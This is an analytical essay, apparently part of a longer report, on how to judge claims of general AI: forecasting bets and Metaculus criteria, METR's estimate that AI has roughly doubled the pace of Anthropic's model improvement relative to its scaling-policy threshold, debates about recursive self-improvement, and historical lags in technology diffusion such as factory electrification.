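- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, summarise it without spoilers or inventions and answer questions about its characters; do much the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
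- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking with a non-expert.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

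The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. For the proofs, AI must convert all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. Using ten completely separate systems would not count. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, within a budget of roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges will decide after the end of 2027.

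If AI does eight or more, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, a bettor who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. Other forecasters were much less confident in Brundage, and in January 2025 Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* also quotes Marcus's interim forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

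The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks, but there is some evidence about individual ones. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, but its games are simple and turn-based, whereas Marcus and Brundage specified almost any video game. Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, which is the kind of work the proof-conversion task involves, but that task requires 20 successes out of 20. The tasks that forbid made-up content look harder than they first appear. The Next Web reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. That is a big improvement, but the rate is still too high to rely on for legal briefs.

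Only six of the tasks on the list are ones that ordinary adults or experts can do, so to reach eight, AI would need to do at least two of the four at the limit of human ability. A reader of the original post objected that the prize-winning tasks verge on superintelligence, which seems right. Almost no human being could do eight of these tasks, so if AI falls short, Marcus will win the bet without having shown that AI lacks general intelligence.

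### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has run two long-standing questions about when someone will publicly announce a general AI system. The easier one concerns "weakly general" AI. A single system must meet four conditions:

- It passes a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest.
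- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

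The question about "general" AI has harder conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces for its own prediction market:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions chosen to expose a machine.
- With a suitable robot body, it assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.
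- It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by Hendrycks and others, and gets at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer.

The system must also be unified, rather than a bundle of specialised programs under one name. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress while building the car.

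The question's wording has varied. A copy from February 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires an average of 90% but sets no minimum for each subject. The exam covers 57 subjects, so a system could score zero in five and still average 90% by scoring nearly 99% in the others.

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. The median forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. Since February, the median for general AI had moved more than two years earlier, from April 2033.

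The weak version is still open, even though models can prove famous theorems. One likely reason is the limit on SAT papers. Any model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten of them, and only its developer could check. A model can therefore be far better at mathematics than any school pupil and still not qualify. The limit was a sensible way to exclude memorisation when it was written, but whether a model passes now depends more on how its training data was assembled than on its mathematical ability.

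The general question can resolve if a developer credibly and confidently states that an existing system meets the criteria. Brockman's "I do think we're there" was not specific enough to count, because it didn't mention the criteria, one of which involves building a toy car.

Fixing criteria in advance doesn't remove every dispute, either. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviewed ten predictions from January about what AI could do by the end of the year. The forecaster had thought AI had clearly fulfilled a prediction about mathematics, but on closer inspection found the result more ambiguous.

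### What the mathematical proofs show

Two more famous results followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. It implies two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. A day after finding the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed.

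These capability milestones are unusually convincing. The answers could not have leaked into the training data, because nobody had them. The best mathematicians had tried these problems for decades, which makes the comparison with humans clear. A computer or a sceptical mathematician can also check a proof line by line.

A benchmark provides a success rate, which a single proof can't. When a company publishes a proof that its system produced, the public learns that the system could solve that problem at least once, but not how many other problems it failed to solve. The public also may not learn how much computing and human guidance the system needed.

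The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that AI can only repeat what people have written. But they are all in mathematics, so they are weak evidence that AI's abilities are general.

Adding up the achievements of different systems would be a further mistake. An unreleased OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalised it. GPT-4.5 passed the short Turing test. Waymo's cars, which appear among the AGI Society's examples, drive themselves through traffic. Together these systems can prove theorems, pass for a person and drive, but none has shown that it can do all three.

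For some purposes, it doesn't matter how many AI systems it takes to do the work. A company that needs a proof and a taxi can buy them separately. But people care about generality because a system that has coped with many unfamiliar tasks will probably cope with the next one. The same prediction can't be made from a collection of specialist systems, because people decided which system to build and use for each task. When a new kind of problem turns up, there may be no system that fits it. The collection would count as one general system if it could choose the right component for itself and handle tasks that nobody had prepared it for, but testers would have to show this by testing the whole collection.

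### How much should a passed test change anyone's mind?

A test result is strong evidence for a claim when the result would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if it were false, but people usually consider only the first condition.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model matches a well-educated adult across most cognitive tasks. The model then passes a test that such a system would pass 95% of the time. A system without this general ability would also pass 80% of the time, perhaps because its training included many similar problems. In 100 cases like this, 20 models would have the general ability and 19 of them would pass, but so would 64 of the other 80. Only 19 of the 83 models that passed would have the general ability, so passing raises the estimate only slightly, from 20% to about 23%.

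A test that a general system would pass 90% of the time, and other systems only 10% of the time, would raise the estimate to 69%, as would a disinterested expert's announcement with the same odds. The general system is slightly less likely to pass this test than the easier one, but passing it is much stronger evidence because other systems usually fail.

Passing many easy tests is weaker evidence than it seems. Passing ten tests like the first one would raise the probability from 20% to 58% if the tests were independent. But five mathematics benchmarks are not independent, because a system that is good only at mathematics will tend to pass all five.

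Failing an easy test, however, can be quite informative. Only 1 of the 20 general models would fail the first test, compared with 16 of the 80 others, so a failure cuts the probability that a model is general to about 6%. Sceptics are therefore right to take an interest in simple mistakes, as long as people would rarely make them.

The hard part is estimating the chance that a system without general intelligence would pass. For ARC-AGI-3, some evidence suggests that this chance is not small. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. According to The Next Web, Nvidia later built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, and few people have called Opus 5 AGI. If a system without general intelligence had a 50% chance of achieving Astra's result, and a general one had a 95% chance, the result would raise a 20% estimate that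 Astra is generally intelligent to 32%. Someone who thinks Opus 5 is also generally intelligent could reasonably arrive at a higher estimate.

Success in the Marcus and Brundage bet would be stronger evidence than failure. Suppose a generally intelligent system had a 40% chance of doing eight of the ten tasks, because several are so hard, and any other system had a 2% chance. Success would then raise the estimated probability that a system is generally intelligent from 20% to 83%, while failure would lower it only to 13%.

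## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Like Marcus and Brundage, Anthropic set its test in advance, specifying how much AI would have to speed up progress before extra safety rules applied. By November 2026 the company was so close to that threshold that people disagreed about whether it had crossed it. The case matters for recursive self-improvement and Clark's claim that the singularity has begun, because both depend on AI making research faster.

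The threshold is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions in the version that took effect in July. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

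This is far more specific than "AGI has arrived" because it gives a property, a cut-off and a baseline. But it leaves the choice of measure open, and Anthropic itself judges whether "expect" and "plausibly" apply.

### From "not yet" to "imminently"

In a risk report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low". A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic held this rating with noticeably less conviction than before, because the best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests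 to distinguish a good model from a better one.

Anthropic was less sure in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an unpublished version of the report, which was read by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The central estimate in that version was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

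METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to warn investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It based this on internal estimates and expectations for future models. The warning is in the risk section, where companies have a legal reason to mention anything that might go wrong, so "may" commits Anthropic to very little. Investors might also welcome the news. METR published its own assessment three days later.

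### How METR measured the pace

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, a small METR team worked at the company, putting in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

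METR learned when each unreleased model became available to most employees, though it did not ask to try the models. Outsiders usually see only the public release, and by then the developer may have been using the model for months to help build its successor.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one number. Indexes of this kind give each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and choose the values that best fit the scores. In a simple version,

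expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*D* − *C*))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Near the top of the scale, one more unit raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, which is why saturated tests make the index unreliable.

The index lets researchers compare models from different years that took different tests, but its units depend on the assumptions behind it. "Twice as fast" means models gained twice as many points a year, and another reasonable way of spacing the points could give a different multiple.

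METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a page on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent rate at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the main analysis understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

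Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. The team said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It based its judgement on the index and on other evidence, most of which is secret.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could describe only the kinds of evidence removed, which included key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

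Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

The reason is plausible, since a method for speeding up research would be valuable to a rival. But the public can examine the 1.9 figure and must take most of the explanation for it on trust. METR's account is more credible than Anthropic's because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Still, METR is not completely free of pressure. It notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

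### Has Anthropic crossed the line?

Cotra thinks AI has already passed the policy's threshold. She works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She argues that progress is about twice as fast and that METR considers AI the main reason. Others could reach a different verdict from the same findings, depending on how they interpret the policy's wording.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the new pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. For AI alone to double the pace while causing 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times its earlier level.

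| Comparison | Multiple of the earlier pace | At least twice? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | Borderline |
| Capability index, main analysis | 1.9 | Just short |
| Capability index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | Some yes, some no |
| Capability index, all developers included | 1.4 | No |
| AI's own contribution, main analysis | 1.7 | No |

As Cotra paraphrases the policy, total progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause of the doubling. She does not say that AI must produce all of it, so 1.7 is not the figure to compare with the cut-off. But Anthropic's public statement in August was about how much faster its research went with AI than it would have without it, and 1.7 is closer to the right figure for that question. The two questions are easy to confuse because both involve a factor of 2.

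The baseline is also a problem. METR compared the current pace with the average over March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate had been 20% above that average, the multiple would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But AI may already have helped a little in 2025, in which case METR's baseline is too fast and the true multiple is higher.

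The criterion also refers to "overall" capabilities, while METR's finding is about well-specified tasks. Choosing a promising research question is not a well-specified task, and METR says the link to wider real-world ability is uncertain.

Finally, the word "expect" makes the threshold easier to reach. If Anthropic expects its next models to push the pace above two, it has met the first condition before anyone measures the change. The phrase "may imminently meet" is therefore odd, because if Anthropic expects to meet the threshold soon, it may already have met it.

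The evidence can't show whether AI has at least doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. Because the threshold is meant to trigger safeguards, it would be sensible to treat a borderline result as crossing it, but a historian would need better evidence to say when the doubling happened.

### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks much of the speedup in late 2025 probably had causes besides AI, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

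The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. In 2024 OpenAI began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems, and the slope of its scores on Epoch's index roughly doubled. Nobody credited AI coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's slope stayed the same until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one would expect some company to be moving at four times the original pace, but each company appears to have doubled its pace only once.

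This explanation fits the public data well. It also affects the baseline, because OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 might count as a sustained rate from before AI contributed much. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic is now moving somewhat faster than OpenAI did then, but nowhere near twice as fast.

It fits less well with METR's view that the causes changed between late 2025 and October 2026. Discovering a better training method gives a company a boost at the start, while help from AI should grow as the models improve. METR says it saw reasons to think that AI had become the main cause, but those reasons are redacted.

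dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found another possibility. Anthropic's scores may have jumped when it introduced Mythos, a new and larger family of models, and then risen 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, partly because the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. A jump combined with a smaller lasting acceleration seems to match the points about as well as a doubling does.

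Changes in who is ahead can also look like an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) shows this with the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's 10 times, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic made up more of it. METR avoided this problem by following one company, but a chart of the best model in the industry is still subject to it.

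### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra then argues, in three steps, that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by a factor of about ten.

The first step separates better software from more hardware. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by how efficiently the company uses that compute, and research improves only the efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute 50 points to a yearly gain of 100. For the gain to reach 200 while compute still adds 50, research has to add 150, three times as much as before. If research had contributed two-thirds of the original gain, its contribution would have to rise from 67 to 167, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3 times.

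The second step separates the researchers' work from the computing power they need for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and assumes that they matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, output grows with the square root of labour, so producing 2 to 3 times the output takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

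The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. A company that moves twice as fast uses up the easy improvements twice as fast. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute were enough to offset the increasing difficulty. The pace of hiring has not doubled, so AI has to provide a growing boost to maintain the new speed. Cotra thinks the necessary boost may have reached a factor of about 10 after several months of faster progress.

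Her comparison is with researchers who live through ten days for each day that passes outside, and do everything faster, including thinking and reading. This differs from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, since ten people get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a test for such claims. A company has a fourfold speedup if it would be just as happy to give up its AI in exchange for having its staff do four hours of work in every hour. In April 2026 the post called it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold speedup.

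### How sturdy is the tenfold figure?

The first input is METR's estimate that progress has doubled. Small changes to this estimate make a large difference because the second step squares it. The table shows the results of Cotra's first two steps for other values that METR considered possible, and for the 1.7 attributable to AI.

| Pace of progress | Labour speedup if research caused two-thirds of earlier progress | Labour speedup if it caused half |
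|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 4.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 16 times | 25 times |

So METR's range from 1.3 to 3 is compatible with anything from a useful assistant to a complete transformation of research.

The square root is also an assumption. For research output to rise 2.5 times, labour has to rise only 3.7 times if its exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, but 21 times if the exponent is 0.3. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than Cobb-Douglas implies, even unlimited labour may not be enough. With a harmonic mean in place of the square root, for example, infinitely fast researchers would only double output, because they would spend all their time waiting for experiments.

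More compute for experiments would reduce the labour required, and METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, the same 2.5-fold rise in output would need about 3 times the labour instead of 6. The company certainly bought a lot of compute. Rijo reports that this included $5 billion on expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter, but some or all of that compute may have been used to serve customers.

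The first step also assumes that points on the capability index are a steady measure of effective compute. A training method that was especially good at raising benchmark scores would look like a larger research advance than it was.

Evidence about the code that Anthropic writes points to a smaller but still substantial figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modelled what the increase would imply if the new code were as good as the old, and every model gave a speedup of more than two. To see why, suppose that coding has an exponent of one-third in a Cobb-Douglas model of a researcher's work. Eight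 times the code then doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Others at METR disagreed with the modelling, and the extra code may well be less valuable than the code people would have written anyway.

Cotra's figure of ten is therefore possible, but it comes from a chain of assumptions rather than a measurement. The public evidence supports little more than "several times faster, if AI really has doubled progress."

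### Why staff surveys mislead

Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR had good reason to treat this as very loose evidence.

In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

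The trial is poor evidence on whether AI slows programmers down now, because it used the far weaker tools of early 2025. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on developers' speed. The later experiments leaned towards a speedup, but they were harder to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Developers also tended to hold back the tasks on which they thought AI would help most, so the experiments probably understated the benefit.

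Company surveys have other problems. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, though it accepted on other grounds that the risk was very low. It also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, which is the situation the July criterion describes.

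An earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users, discussed in *wunan's Shortform*, found a median reported speedup of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. The gap suggests that a few enthusiasts' high estimates raised the mean. One participant in that discussion cited METR's trial as a reason not to believe either figure.

Even if staff accurately report how much faster they work, their answers don't show how much faster the company is. Suppose that testing an idea takes 12 days of a researcher's work, followed by 10 days of waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the researcher 12 times faster, the work takes one day and the whole test takes 11 days instead of 22, so the project is only twice as fast. The staff could therefore be right about their own work without contradicting METR's result, but their answers can't confirm it either.

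### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Whether the loop of recursive self-improvement runs away or fades depends mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Suppose that AI does all the research, that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do, and that the first such doubling takes six months. If each doubling of total research effort to date yields two doublings of efficiency, the next three doublings of efficiency take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If it yields only half a doubling, they take one, two and four years, and progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research.

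The need for compute to run experiments can change the result. Under Cotra's square-root formula, doubling the AI's labour while holding experiment compute fixed raises research output by only 41%. The favourable case then no longer explodes, and each doubling takes six months. Real companies also add compute, which would speed this up. In July 2026, METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

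People who expect a rapid loop think current evidence already favours it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Clark was a little more cautious in May, giving a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028.

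These forecasters can point out that others have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the length of tasks that AI can complete, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending and could no longer grow as fast. METR's assessment shows no sign of that slowdown at Anthropic yet.

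Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. His view is compatible with the claim that AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, because one doubling doesn't show that the next will be as easy.

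*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) supports the slower view with data from inside OpenAI and Google. An AI's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that some forecasters estimated from scores on Epoch's index were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

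AI that can be trusted only with short tasks needs people to choose the tasks and combine the results, which is a serious problem for predictions of full automation within a year. It is a much smaller problem for the claim that AI has doubled the pace of research, because a company can benefit enormously from giving AI thousands of short tasks. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with this. AI was mainly helping people and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

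Those who think the loop is compounding expect Anthropic's models to start gaining well over 29 index points a year in 2027, even without faster growth in compute. The other side thinks the company has had a one-off boost from better training methods, and expects the rate to stay near 29 or fall back towards 15. Anthropic will need harder benchmarks to tell which is right, because its current ones are close to saturation.

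## Why can capability run ahead of change in society?

METR's best guess is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to. Output, wages and employment may not speed up too, even though companies can start using a new model on the day it goes on sale. Companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and official statistics miss much of what they invest in this reorganisation. AI may also improve only a small part of the economy, or fail to improve the tasks that slow everything else down.

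### From a new method to a changed way of working

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four stages in the progress of a technology. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process through which adoption grows across firms, institutions and daily life, and it may require changes to organisations, social norms and laws. Narayanan gives an example from programming in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models made AI code editors possible, and some people now use AI to make simple apps for themselves. Extremely personalised software might come later.

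Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mainly tests knowledge of the law, which is what language models are best at. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about the result, so it is much harder to test.

Where mistakes are dangerous, the need for safety slows every later stage. AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because engineers had to keep each round safe on real roads. Testing can also miss serious faults. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with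 false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

In safer work, the limit on AI's effect is often how much people use it. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor report a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. At the same rate of saving, using AI for half of all working hours would have produced a gain of 12.5%. These figures are more than two years old, but they show that AI can have many users and still have little effect on output.

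The survey also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which took three years to reach 20% of adults. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each. Their criticism is fair, but a low price is also a reason AI could spread quickly.

### Forty years of electric motors

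The best-known historical example of slow diffusion comes from the economic historian Paul David, who in 1990 compared computers with electric power. Pethokoukis (2023) quotes David's main figures in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. By 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. Neither share passed half until the 1920s.

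*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factory owners used steam and electric power in those decades. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the machines to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory stopped. When owners first bought electric motors, many put them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but the work inside hadn't changed.

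Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave every machine its own motor. This finally let managers place machines in the order of the work instead of in rows under a shaft, and build lighter, single-storey factories. By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78% of the power for factory machinery. According to Devine, output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. It rose by 72% between 1919 and 1929 alone. Electrification was probably not the only cause, but the timing fits, since the boom came when factories changed their layout rather than when they bought their first motors.

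David thought the delay was largely because replacing steam-era factories that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose an old factory costs $80 to run for each unit it produces, while a new electric one costs $65 to run, plus $25 a unit to pay for the building. Replacing the old factory would raise its owner's full cost from $80 to $90 a unit. Someone who has no factory yet would choose electricity, because a new steam factory with the same building cost would come to $105 a unit. In this example, the better technology spreads only as old factories wear out and new firms enter.

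A newer technology didn't necessarily spread faster. The motors that mattered most for productivity were the small ones that drove individual tools, and their share of factory power grew by about 26% a year between 1899 and 1914. Between 1979 and 1997, computers' share of the services that American firms got from their equipment grew at almost exactly the same rate.

### Investment that the statistics miss

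In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later proposed what they called the productivity J-curve as an explanation for such delays.

When a company adopts a technology like the computer, it also has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and clean up its data. In the 1990s, owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times the purchase price. Much of this spending creates lasting assets, but national accounts record the cost and leave out most of the assets.

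Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop production work to reorganise the company around AI. Output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the company is also producing new skills and procedures. In the third year all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units, so measured productivity rises by a third. The statistics understated productivity in the first two years and overstated it in the third. A graph of measured productivity dips before it rises, like a letter J.

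Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the missing investment from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and machines are worth, some of the difference should reflect skills and procedures. When they included the missing investment that went with computer hardware and software, their estimate of the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

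The J-curve can be too convenient a defence of AI, because a company that wastes its money on AI shows the same early dip as one that invests wisely. Share prices aren't a reliable way to distinguish the two either, since investors may be too optimistic about AI. The dip is evidence of investment only if a rise follows, so anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak figures should say when they expect that rise.

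### Large improvements to a small share

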